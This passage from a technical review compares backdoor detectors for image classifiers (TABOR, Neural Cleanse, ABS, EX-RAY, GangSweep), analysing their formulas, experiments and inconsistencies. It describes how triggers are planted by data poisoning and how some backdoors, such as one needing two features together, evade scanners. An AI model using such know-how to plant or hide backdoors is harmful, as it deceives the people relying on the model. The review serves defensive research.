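| 4-by-4 square in the middle | 16 | 16 | −8.3 |
| 16 isolated pixels | 16 | 64 | −6.9 |
| 100 isolated pixels | 100 | 400 | −3.2 |

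The corner square and the 16 isolated pixels both have a mask L1 norm of 16, so they would be equally suspicious by mask size alone. Their TABOR scores differ by about 2.1.

Size and shape dominate the score unless an accuracy is close to zero, even though the score includes several accuracies. Halving one accuracy raises the score by 0.69, the same as doubling the number of pixels. A corner square that worked on only one image in ten would still score −6.7, well below 100 scattered pixels that worked on every image.

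The printed formula also fails in two extreme cases. A pattern that covers every pixel has no edges, so s is 0 and the score falls to minus infinity, the most suspicious value. A pixel counts towards n only if the product of its mask value and colour is above zero, so none of the pixels in a purely black trigger count. Guo and colleagues used black squares in half of their ImageNet tests, so either their program counted pixels differently or the reconstructed squares were not quite black.

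### Forty backdoored models

Guo and colleagues compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on road signs and on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they trained one clean model and 20 models with a BadNets backdoor. Half of the triggers were plain squares at the top left or bottom right, and the other half were Firefox logos at the top right or bottom left. The triggers were 6 to 14 pixels wide on the road signs and 20 to 100 pixels wide on the photographs, which were 224 pixels wide. The largest covered about a fifth of the image.

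TABOR flagged the right target class in all 40 backdoored models and flagged nothing in the two clean ones. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in 14 of the 20 backdoored road-sign models and 18 of the 20 backdoored ImageNet models. It also flagged the wrong class in one backdoored road-sign model and flagged the clean road-sign model as backdoored.

When TABOR detected a backdoor, it typically flagged some uninfected classes as well. The original table marks these cases with a half-filled circle, which is easy to mistake for the open circle that marks a failure. TABOR has no open circles, so the table is consistent with Guo and colleagues' statement that it succeeded in every setting. They argue that the extra flags do little harm because a user can repair those classes too without losing accuracy.

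The TABOR paper uses precision, recall and F1 to measure how closely a reconstructed trigger matches the planted one. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the mask covers. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Each cell below gives the value for Neural Cleanse, then TABOR.

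| Data and trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 | Neural Cleanse's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, 8-pixel square, bottom right | 0.578 / 0.948 | 0.578 / 0.984 | 0.578 / 0.966 | Missed |
| Road signs, 14-pixel square, top left | 0.561 / 0.816 | 0.281 / 0.980 | 0.374 / 0.890 | Missed |
| Road signs, 8-pixel logo, top right | 0.448 / 1.000 | 0.732 / 0.285 | 0.556 / 0.443 | Wrong class |
| ImageNet, 60-pixel square, top left | 0.670 / 0.997 | 0.043 / 0.932 | 0.080 / 0.963 | Found |
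| ImageNet, 100-pixel square, bottom right | 0.000 / 0.913 | 0.000 / 0.438 | undefined / 0.592 | Missed |
| ImageNet, 20-pixel logo, bottom left | 1.000 / 0.048 | 0.135 / 0.011 | 0.239 / 0.018 | Missed |

TABOR had the higher F1 on 18 of the 20 road-sign models and on nearly all the ImageNet models. It reconstructed square triggers much better than logo triggers. On ImageNet, its masks never covered more than 27.1% of a logo.

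A method can detect a backdoor correctly even when it reconstructs the trigger poorly. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor with the 60-pixel square, although its mask covered only 4.3% of the square. TABOR's mask for the 20-pixel logo covered about 1% of the logo, and more than 95% of the mask lay outside it. Guo and colleagues define a pattern that barely overlaps with the planted trigger as incorrect, but the table lists this case as a success because TABOR identified the right class.

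Neural Cleanse did much worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in those of its developers, Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on road signs, but in Guo and colleagues' tests Neural Cleanse missed every white square in the bottom right corner, including one of 6 by 6 pixels. Guo and colleagues suggest that changing a trigger's size, shape or position changes how many other working patterns the search encounters, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues also varied the size. The two groups may have used different networks or settings.

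The TABOR paper is also inconsistent about how well Neural Cleanse performed. Guo and colleagues trained two deeper networks, one with an 8-pixel square trigger on road signs and one with a 40-pixel logo trigger on ImageNet. They report that TABOR and Neural Cleanse both found the right trigger without false detections, and that this matched the results for the shallower networks. But in their main table, Neural Cleanse missed both triggers in the shallower networks. The size of TABOR's advantage over Neural Cleanse is therefore uncertain, even if TABOR's own detections are correct.

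Both scanners also found the right class in a face-recognition model with a backdoor from the Trojan Attack. Neither reconstructed the trigger well, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its irregular colours.

### Two backdoors in one model

Guo and colleagues tested road-sign and ImageNet networks with two planted triggers, which led either to different classes or to the same class. When the triggers led to different classes, TABOR found both target classes and flagged no others. Neural Cleanse flagged only wrong classes on ImageNet. According to the paper's text, Neural Cleanse found no backdoor on road signs, but according to a figure caption, it detected one, with some false positives.

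When both triggers led to the same class, each scanner detected a backdoor but reconstructed only one of the triggers. TABOR's extra penalties do not help because, like Neural Cleanse, it returns one mask per class. The researchers then used unlearning to remove the reconstructed trigger and scanned the models again. TABOR found the remaining trigger in the road-sign model but not in the ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither.

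Guo and colleagues conclude that an accurate reconstruction may be enough to repair a model that takes small images, while models that take larger images also need a better repair method. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only one model per dataset. Wang and colleagues had more success with repeated unlearning, but their nine triggers were identical squares.

### Do six weights make the search unreliable?

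In their review of earlier methods, Zhu and colleagues, who developed GangSweep, object that TABOR's four penalties and many weights make it hard for the search to converge.

Guo and colleagues had already tested how the choice of weights affects detection. On one road-sign model whose trigger was an 8-by-8 white square, they chose two values a hundredfold apart for each of TABOR's six weights and ran all 64 combinations. For Neural Cleanse, they tried four values of its single weight, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷. The changes had almost no effect on detection by either method. They credit this to the automatic adjustment of the weights.

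This is a reasonable answer for that model. The combinations changed the ratio between any two weights by a factor of up to 10,000, so the test covered the kind of error that the schedule cannot correct. But the test used one simple trigger on small images, and it set λ₁ to 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, while the main road-sign experiments used 10⁻⁶.

TABOR needed different settings for larger images. For ImageNet and the face-recognition model, Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 10⁻³, a thousand times the road-sign value, and replaced the elastic net on Δ′ with the L1 norm. They describe the weights in their main experiments as the best values they found by hand. Researchers who planted the triggers can tell whether a setting works, but a user with an unknown model has no trigger to compare the results with. Zhu and colleagues' objection therefore remains unanswered for large images.

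### The 2020 version

In November 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues presented a simpler version of TABOR in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. After studying candidate triggers from five datasets, they listed only two faults, excessive size and extra pixels around the real trigger. They kept the size penalty R₁ and dropped the other three penalties. They justified the elastic net by saying that it can leave fewer non-zero values than the L1 norm in large images.

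The check for surplus pixels became a separate pruning step. Once the search has produced a mask m and a pattern Δ, the program looks for a second mask, m̂, that keeps only the pixels necessary for the target class:

minimise ℓ( f(x′·m̂), t ) + λ·E(m̂)

Unlike R₄, this step has its own size penalty, so it does put pressure on surplus pixels. The new score measures how much the pruning removed:

A = log( (|m| − |m̂|) / d² ) − log(a_att)

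Planted triggers should shrink little and succeed often, and so score low. If the trigger always works, a mask in a 32-by-32 image that shrinks from 20 to 16 scores −5.5, and one that shrinks from 300 to 100 scores −1.6. A mask that did not shrink at all would score minus infinity. The score does not directly measure shape or size.

Guo and colleagues tested this version on one clean and 20 backdoored models for each of five datasets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. They also applied the new score to the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the search. The table shows the number of backdoored models, out of 20, in which each combination of search and score flagged the right class.

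| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse's triggers with TABOR's score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Road signs | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Across all five datasets, the new score raised the number of correct detections from 54 to 82 out of 100, and TABOR's own search added the remaining 18. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from the score, so many of Neural Cleanse's failures there came from judging triggers by size. TABOR also flagged uninfected classes in 11 models: five for road signs, four for ImageNet and two for YouTube Face.

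TABOR found no backdoor in any of the five clean models, but five are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate. Neural Cleanse flagged the clean road-sign and ImageNet models, although the 2019 table had shown a correct result for the ImageNet model.

Some of the 2020 results seem to come from the 2019 experiments, although the 2020 paper describes a different search. Its average F1 scores for road signs are 0.447 for Neural Cleanse and 0.638 for TABOR, and for ImageNet they are 0.110 and 0.424. Apart from rounding, all four match the averages of the individual values in the 2019 table. The ImageNet average for Neural Cleanse even includes an apparent misprint from that table, an F1 of 0.616 where the precision and recall give about 0.06.

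The researchers also repaired the models by unlearning the triggers each scanner had detected. With TABOR's triggers, the average attack success rate after repair was 1.5% on road signs and 5.8% on ImageNet. With Neural Cleanse's triggers, it remained at 75.5% and 89.6%. Much of this difference comes from detection, because a user cannot unlearn a trigger that the scan missed.

### Corners and black boxes

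Later papers disagree about whether the 2019 TABOR paper covers only triggers that are simple shapes in the corners of images. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) says TABOR doesn't restrict a trigger's size, shape or location, which contradicts the TABOR paper's stated scope. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes the corner assumption correctly. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* says TABOR also assumes that a trigger is very small and compact.

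The formulas are less strict than the stated scope. None requires the trigger to be in a corner, and R₃ only requires that the network can still recognise the object when the trigger area is blank. A small sticker on an empty part of a stop sign could meet that condition. Guo and colleagues open their paper with a similar example, a sticky note on a stop sign. But all 40 triggers in the main 2019 experiments were in corners, so those results do not show how well TABOR finds triggers elsewhere.

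The 2020 problem statement drops the corner restriction, but Guo and colleagues keep the assumption behind it. They expect a planted trigger to be fairly small and to leave the main object visible, because a person or a second model could otherwise notice it. They acknowledge that an attacker might risk a more noticeable trigger, in which case the penalties would steer the search away from it. As a fallback, they suggest combining Neural Cleanse's search with TABOR's score. They leave irregular shapes such as watermarks to future work, although TABOR detected one watermark trigger from the Trojan Attack.

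The 2019 paper describes TABOR as suitable for black-box models, which is hard to reconcile with a search that needs gradients. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) points out that methods that reconstruct triggers, such as Neural Cleanse, need access to the network's parameters. A program could estimate the gradients from the outputs by changing one value at a time. But for a 32-by-32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern has 3,072, so every step of the search would require more than 4,000 extra tests on each image. The 2020 version no longer limits the user to the model's outputs.

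## ABS: stimulating neurons one at a time

Neural Cleanse and TABOR search for a trigger pattern for every class without examining the network's internal neurons. ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, first changes the activation of one internal neuron at a time to find those that can push any image towards the same class. It then uses these neurons to search for a trigger. Liu and colleagues took the idea from electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to selected neurons and observe the response.

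### Why one neuron might be enough

An attacker training a backdoor usually includes some pictures twice in the training set, once unchanged with the correct label and once with the trigger and the target label. The two images differ only in the trigger, so training makes the trigger a strong feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues reason that one neuron or a small set of neurons will represent this feature, and they call these neurons compromised. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the network predicts the target class.

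The trigger also has to work on every image. In a clean model, the output for a class is high only in limited regions, where many neurons have suitable activations at once. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, α and β. In a clean model, a plot of the class output against the two activations forms a hill. In the backdoored model, a sharp ridge appears wherever α is about 70, whatever the value of β. Changing α alone crosses this ridge from any starting point, so ABS can start from any clean image and needs only one per class.

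### The neuron stimulation function

The neuron stimulation function records what happens along such a path. For a neuron α, an image and a class i, it is

Zᵢ(x) = the network's output for class i when α has activation x

while every other neuron in α's layer keeps the activation it had on that image. The outputs are logits, the raw values that the network later converts into probabilities.

The ABS paper gives a toy example of a network that distinguishes airplanes from cars. On an ordinary picture, neuron α has an activation of 20 and the output for "car" is 0.1. Raising α to 70 while neuron β stays at 0 increases that output to 1.2, and the network classifies the picture as a car. If the output peaks in the same way on other images, α becomes a candidate for a compromised neuron. Varying β produces no such peak.

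These functions have a simple form in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. With α's neighbours fixed, a neuron in the next layer computes

max(0, w·x + c)

where w is the weight of its connection to α, and c combines the neighbours' contributions and the bias. The result is zero on one side of the turn point x = −c/w and a straight line on the other. Each later layer adds up such curves and applies ReLU again, which can create further turn points. Every Zᵢ(x) is therefore a continuous chain of straight segments.

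A few invented weights reproduce the toy case. Suppose two neurons in the next layer compute max(0, x − 50) and max(0, x − 70), and the output for "car" is

0.1 + 0.055·max(0, x − 50) − 0.11·max(0, x − 70)

The output stays at 0.1 until x reaches 50, climbs to 1.2 at 70 and returns to 0.1 at 90.

A program could calculate all the turn points exactly, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples the curves instead. It runs the part of the network after α with different values of x, starting from the activation observed on the image and moving in both directions. Every curve is a straight line beyond its last turn point, so when the slopes have stayed constant for several samples, ABS takes increasingly large steps to check that they remain constant, then stops. When decreasing x, it stops at zero because a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation.

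Sampling at regular intervals could miss a narrow peak. In the invented example, samples at 10, 50 and 90 all give 0.1, so the curve looks flat. If three consecutive samples do not lie roughly on a line, ABS takes more samples between them. It also uses different sampling points for different classes, since the curves for several classes often bend at the same point. Suppose the output for "airplane" is 1.0 − 0.03·max(0, x − 50). Samples at 20, 60 and 100 give 1.0, 0.7 and −0.5, which do not lie on a line, so ABS samples that range more densely and finds the peak for "car". The method is still an approximation, so it could miss a sufficiently narrow peak.

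### Choosing candidate neurons

Many harmless neurons can also raise the output for some class, so ABS ranks the neurons. A neuron's lift for a class on one image is the peak of the class's stimulation function minus the class's output on the unaltered image. For each neuron and class, ABS ignores the image that already belongs to the class and takes the smallest lift on the remaining images. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest class lifts.

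The table shows the calculation for two invented neurons in a three-class model, with one image per class. Each cell gives the lifts on the images of the other two classes, then the smaller lift.

| Class | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 and 8, minimum 8 | 12 and 10, minimum 10 |
| Deer | 1 and 2, minimum 1 | 14 and 1, minimum 1 |
| Ship | 2 and 0.5, minimum 0.5 | 9 and 15, minimum 9 |
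| Gap between the top two classes | 7 | 1 |

ABS ranks neuron P above neuron Q, even though Q has the larger lifts. Q raises "deer" strongly on one image but hardly at all on the other, and a backdoor should work on both. ABS therefore uses the minimum lift across images, so one large lift isn't enough. Q also raises "car" and "ship" by similar amounts, which suggests that it represents something the two classes share. In a real model, Liu and colleagues found a harmless neuron that likewise lifted two classes about equally.

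ABS keeps the ten highest-ranked neurons. Qiu and colleagues note that in practice ABS examines only certain layers, because testing every neuron would take a lot of computation.

### Reconstructing a trigger from a neuron

A high rank shows only that artificially changing the neuron would alter the model's answer, and it may be impossible to produce that change with an image. Neurons in the same layer respond to overlapping parts of the input, so a pattern that strongly activates one harmless neuron usually activates others, which can cancel its effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues call this confounding.

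ABS gives an example from a backdoored digit classifier in which a harmless neuron and a compromised neuron had similar stimulation functions. The harmless neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on any of the inputs, including those with the trigger, and at that level it did not raise the output for any class. An input with the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each candidate. It stamps a mask m and a pattern on an image x in the same way as Neural Cleanse, and uses gradient descent to minimise

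w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ + w₃·|m| − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

Here f₁ is the candidate's activation and f₂ is the change in its neighbours' activations. The search raises the candidate's activation while keeping the rest of the layer steady, as in the stimulation. The third term keeps the mask small. If the mask exceeds a fixed limit, normally 6% of the image, the program adds a much larger penalty. SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how alike two images look. It matters only for filters.

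This formula does not include the target class, so the success rate of the resulting trigger is much more informative than in Neural Cleanse.

The results did not depend much on w₂ and w₃, the weights for patch triggers. On one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues varied each of these weights ten-thousandfold, and the average success rate stayed at 98%. The rate also stayed at 98% when w₄, the weight for filters, was between 0.1 and 10, but it dropped to 25% at 100 and 10% at 1,000.

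An attacker can also use a photo filter as a trigger. Liu and colleagues tested two Instagram filters: Nashville, which adds a yellowish tint and more contrast to a picture, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with a hint of blue. A filter changes each image differently, so no single mask and pattern can describe it.

For these triggers, ABS searches for a transformation. It stacks the original image with three processed copies, which contain the maximum, minimum and average values in each pixel's neighbourhood, and multiplies the stack by a set of adjustable numbers to produce the new image. The SSIM term keeps the picture recognisable. This single-layer transformation is enough for the two filters, but Liu and colleagues left more complex transformations to later work.

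### REASR

The final test checks whether a reconstructed trigger works on images that the search has not used. ABS builds the trigger with 30% of the available images and stamps it on the rest. The share of stamped images that the network assigns to the target class is the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger, or REASR.

To decide whether a model is backdoored, ABS also reconstructs triggers for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It flags the model if one of its candidates has an unusually high REASR compared with these. Liu and colleagues report the raw REASRs instead of the verdicts, because the verdicts depend on further settings. Their results therefore show how well REASR separates backdoored models from clean ones, but not how many false alarms the complete procedure would produce.

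### Results on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves by poisoning the data, and took the other seven from earlier studies, including BadNets, the Trojan Attack and Neural Cleanse. For their own models, they used nine triggers: five patches, two faint patterns spread over the image and the two filters. Most of the patches covered about 6% of the image. For patches and filters on the smaller datasets, they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data. ABS received one image per class.

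The table gives the range of REASR across the different triggers and the highest REASR in any clean model.

| Data | Backdoored models | Their REASR | Clean models | Highest REASR in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 90–100% | 80 | 80% |
| German road signs | 70 | 93–100% | 60 | 65% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 90–100% | 1 | 20% |
| Face recognition | 2 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Age recognition | 1 | 100% | 1 | 38% |
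| US traffic-sign detection | 3 | 77–98% | 1 | 5% |

Within each dataset, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones. But no single cutoff would work across all the datasets, because some clean CIFAR-10 models reached 80%, while the lowest-scoring backdoored model, a traffic-sign detector with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, reached 77%.

The gap on CIFAR-10 is also narrower than it looks. Each CIFAR-10 scan starts with ten images, so one image changes REASR by at least ten percentage points. Among the 20 clean models of one CIFAR-10 architecture, two reached 80% and most were below 65%. The last four datasets in the table have only one clean model each, which is too few to establish a normal score.

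Measurements inside the networks support the premise for these attacks. On average, ABS found two to eight neurons per model that each led to a successful trigger. In one group of CIFAR-10 models, the triggers built from these neurons raised the highest output from about 10 to 113. Triggers built from the rejected candidates raised it only from about 9 to 18, as one would expect if those neurons were confounded with their neighbours. Most reconstructed triggers looked like the planted ones, although some appeared in a different part of the image because the backdoor worked in any position.

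ABS may be usable without any clean images. Liu and colleagues scanned 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 models using one artificial image per class, generated from the model itself. REASR fell below 80% for only three models. The researchers caution that this small test does not show that the approach works in general.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. For one age model, ABS found a pattern that made the model classify 88.1% of 1,000 test images as people aged 25 to 32. The next highest rate among the 15 age models was 57%. They call the model suspicious, "or at least faulty". One gender model reached 85.9%, but it hardly stands out because the others ranged from 55% to 83%.

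### Antlers and other natural triggers

The patterns that ABS reconstructed from the high-scoring clean CIFAR-10 models looked like antlers and made the models classify images as deer. Liu and colleagues found that most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so some networks learn to classify almost any image with antlers as a deer. Pasting antlers onto a picture of a truck can then have the same effect as a planted trigger.

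The association comes from the training photographs, so the antlers are a natural trigger. A planted trigger also becomes a strong feature of the target class, and either kind of trigger can work through a single neuron. ABS has no step that distinguishes the two. Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether the reconstructed pattern occurs in clean images of the target class, but did not implement this.

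In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), several of whom also developed ABS, introduced a similar check that compares neurons instead of pixels. Their example is a clean ImageNet model that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos, which are small songbirds. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eye and beak makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

EX-RAY takes a trigger from a scanner such as ABS and looks for two sets of neurons:

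1. the smallest set whose activations the program can swap between images of the original class and images of the target class to exchange the network's answers;
2. the smallest set that does the same for images of the original class with and without the trigger.

If the sets overlap enough, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. The junco's beak should pass this test, while a yellow square that makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos should not. The test can give the wrong result when a planted trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one case, the trigger was a red polygon, and one class of sign had red borders while the other had white, so EX-RAY wrongly classified the model as clean.

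Natural triggers are common in ordinary models. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of them in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. One trigger covered only 0.9% of the image and worked on 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images. They attribute most natural triggers to the composition of the datasets, as with the antlers.

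Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. On this view, an alarm about antlers is correct. *EX-RAY*, by Liu and colleagues, treats such an alarm as false because nobody tampered with the model and its creator should not take the blame. Which view is right depends on the purpose of the scan. A buyer checking whether a supplier is honest needs to separate the two kinds of trigger, while an engineer who wants a robust classifier has reason to worry about both.

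Natural triggers are also harder to remove by unlearning than injected ones, because the network needs some of the same features to recognise the class. EX-RAY applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models and then measured the triggers it could still find. Their average size grew from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy.

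### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Natural features can also mislead Neural Cleanse. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Neural Cleanse starts gradient descent from random values, and its result depended on the random seed. In 60% of runs, it found a pattern close to the rectangle. In the other 40%, it found one that probably represented an airplane's wing. The wing pattern may be no smaller than the patterns for uninfected classes, so the outlier test can miss the backdoor. ABS is partly protected because stimulation directs its search towards a particular neuron.

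Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times on each model and averaged the results to allow for the effect of the seed. They counted a detection as correct if the flagged classes included the target. The table covers seven combinations of dataset and network, four for CIFAR-10 and three for road signs.

| Trigger | ABS, average REASR | Neural Cleanse, detection rate with one image per class | Neural Cleanse, detection rate with all training images |
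|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and faint patterns | 98–100% | 7–33% | 60–78% |
| Filters | 97–100% | 17% | 17–33% |

The original table labels all these figures as detection accuracy, but only the Neural Cleanse figures give the share of backdoored models detected. The ABS figures give the average share of images on which the reconstructed triggers worked (REASR), so an average of 98% does not mean that ABS detected 98% of the models. ABS probably did detect more backdoored models than Neural Cleanse, since almost every backdoored model scored above every clean one in its dataset, but the table does not show how many more.

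The number of images strongly affected Neural Cleanse's results. With few images, it can find a small pattern that works on all of them by chance, even for an uninfected class. With one image per class, it missed the backdoor in one of Wang and colleagues' own road-sign models, but it found the backdoor with the full training set. Liu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse with other settings and with artificially varied images. On one type of network, these changes raised its detection rate for patches and faint patterns from 27% to 60%, but lowered the share of clean models it classified correctly from 100% to 72%.

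Later methods need even fewer images than ABS. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) reconstructed triggers for ImageNet models from one image in total, with success rates close to 100%.

In the ABS paper's tests on one type of CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with triggers covering 6%, and none with larger triggers. The ABS paper describes these results as consistent with the Neural Cleanse paper. However, the Neural Cleanse paper reports detecting triggers that covered up to about 19% of the image for road signs and 39% for faces, so the 6% limit does not apply to all models.

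ABS depends on the limit the user sets for the mask, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as independent of trigger size. The table shows the average REASR on backdoored CIFAR-10 models for two limits.

| Size of the planted trigger | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 40% |
| Limit of 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

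The test included no clean models, so it couldn't measure the false alarms that a generous limit might cause. A larger mask leaves room for larger natural triggers, such as a whole pair of antlers. In Liu and colleagues' *EX-RAY* paper, ABS flagged 17 of 20 clean models from the original ABS study with a limit of 256 pixels, which is 25% of a CIFAR-10 image, and all 20 with a limit of 600 pixels. It also caught all five backdoored models at both limits, but a scanner that flags nearly everything is of little use. False alarms also increased with the limit in the TrojAI competition.

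Adding the EX-RAY check reduced the false alarms to three and four out of 20, without missing a backdoored model. In a larger evaluation, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) found that ABS, Neural Cleanse and a third scanner judged only 50–70% of models correctly when the triggers were large or varied between images. Adding EX-RAY raised their accuracy to 80–88%. The size limit therefore involves much the same trade-off as Neural Cleanse's threshold, between missing large triggers and flagging natural ones.

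### Backdoors for one source class

With a source-specific backdoor, only images of the source class give ABS useful evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this case on a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, each of which made the model classify images of one class as the next, for example "horse" as "ship". They gave ABS five additional images per class to check the reconstructed triggers.

ABS reached a REASR of 100% for nine of the ten backdoors. For "horse to ship" it reached only 17%, which Liu and colleagues count as a miss. On the clean model, ABS found a pattern, again resembling antlers, that turned all the test images of one class into deer. False alarms like this are more likely in this setting because a natural trigger needs to work on only one class, and some pairs of classes already look alike. The test included just one backdoored model, so nine out of ten is a weak estimate of how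 often ABS would succeed.

### The single-neuron and single-trigger assumptions

Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes one trigger per target class. If two triggers led to the same class, training might assign them to different neurons, or to neurons that also serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues conclude that ABS cannot handle several triggers for one class. ABS might still find such triggers, because it builds a separate trigger for each of ten neurons. But Liu and colleagues did not test this case, so there is no evidence that ABS would find even one of them.

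The assumption that a single neuron can set off the backdoor is more fundamental, because ABS never changes two neurons together. Suppose the output for the target class rises only when neurons α and β are both high. Raising either one alone would then have no effect, so both would rank low and ABS would not try to build a trigger for them.

Models often had several compromised neurons, but each was sufficient by itself, so ABS had several chances to find the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed triggers for 15 models from all the compromised neurons together, the results looked no better than those from one neuron. This supports using single neurons for these backdoors, but does not show what would happen if a backdoor needed a group of neurons.

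Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with additional loss terms intended to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected all of the backdoored models, although it had to try the 40 highest-ranked neurons instead of ten. They stopped strengthening the loss terms when accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than 3%, so the test covers only backdoors that leave the model reasonably accurate.

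Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, built a backdoor on which ABS failed. It responded only when two features appeared in the image together, which broke ABS's assumption that one neuron is enough. They could test ABS on only this one of their attacks, because the published program accepted only CIFAR-10 and one network architecture. The result doesn't show how often the assumption fails. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also identifies ABS's reliance on a link between one neuron and the backdoor as a weakness.

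Liu and colleagues point out that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons with little change to the program, but the number of possible groups makes this difficult. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. ABS would need a way to predict which neurons interact, and Liu and colleagues left this to future work.

Some later methods avoid choosing a single neuron. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) selects a percentage of the neurons in a layer as those associated with the backdoor. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to all the hidden activations at once. The image's contribution stays bounded as the noise grows, so the network's predictions depend less and less on the image. In clean models the predictions then spread over many classes, while in backdoored models most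 of them fall on the target class.

Ren and colleagues observed this with five kinds of backdoor. The effect was weaker in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The answers also spread out again at higher noise levels. The method can point to a target class but, unlike ABS, it does not reconstruct a trigger that a user could inspect or unlearn.

### What changed for the TrojAI competition

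According to the notes Liu published with the code, the version of ABS that its developers entered in TrojAI adds a loss term to the 2019 paper's search that raises the target class's output, making ABS more like Neural Cleanse. This may help when activating one neuron is not quite enough to change the model's prediction, but it also makes the success rate (REASR) a less independent test, because the search now optimizes for the outcome that REASR measures.

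Liu and colleagues' *EX-RAY* paper describes the competition version as a search for a small patch that moves all images from one class to another. That version uses the neurons' behaviour mainly to narrow down the possible target classes. The PurduePAML *Exray* code page confirms that the submission also included the check for natural triggers.

In the notes, Liu also recommends using more than one image per class, although one was enough for the experiments in the paper. The program for CIFAR-10 comes with a set of ten images and a set of 50, and the larger set can make the results more stable.

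## GangSweep: training a generator to produce triggers

Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS usually look for one fixed pattern that works on every image. GangSweep instead trains a second neural network, called a generator, for each class. The generator takes a clean image and produces a perturbation, a change that should cause the image to be classified as that class. The perturbation can differ for every image, so Zhu and colleagues use the similarity between perturbations as evidence of a backdoor. If the class is a backdoor's target, they expect nearly the same perturbation each time, because the same trigger works on every image.

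### The generator and its two losses

The generator G has an architecture that other researchers had used to convert images from one style to another. GangSweep scales the generator's output to values between 0 and 1 and adds it to the image:

x′ = x + G(x)

As written, this formula can only brighten pixels, so it suits a white trigger better than a black one. The mask in Neural Cleanse can replace a pixel with any colour.

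The generator's training combines two losses. One measures how far the suspect model is from choosing class t:

L_adv = max( highest probability of any other class − probability of t, k )

With k = 0, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the loss is 0.15 if the model assigns x′ a probability of 0.40 for class t and 0.55 for the most likely other class. The loss falls to zero once t is the most likely class, even by a narrow margin. The paper describes k as a way to encourage confident answers, but only a negative k would do so.

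The other loss, L_pert, is the average L2 norm of the perturbations. The total is

L = L_pert + α·L_adv

The weight α starts at 2. After each iteration, the program sets α to ½ if L_pert is larger than L_adv and to 2 if it is smaller. The search therefore focuses on shrinking the perturbation when it is large and on changing the model's answer when the attack is failing.

The printed formulas leave the scale of the two losses unclear. If the model outputs probabilities, L_adv can't exceed 1, so the loss for an unchanged image is at most 2. A white 4-by-4 square on the black background of a digit has an L2 norm of 4, so the generator would get a lower loss by changing nothing than by reproducing the trigger. Since it did reproduce triggers, the program probably scales the norm or uses logits.

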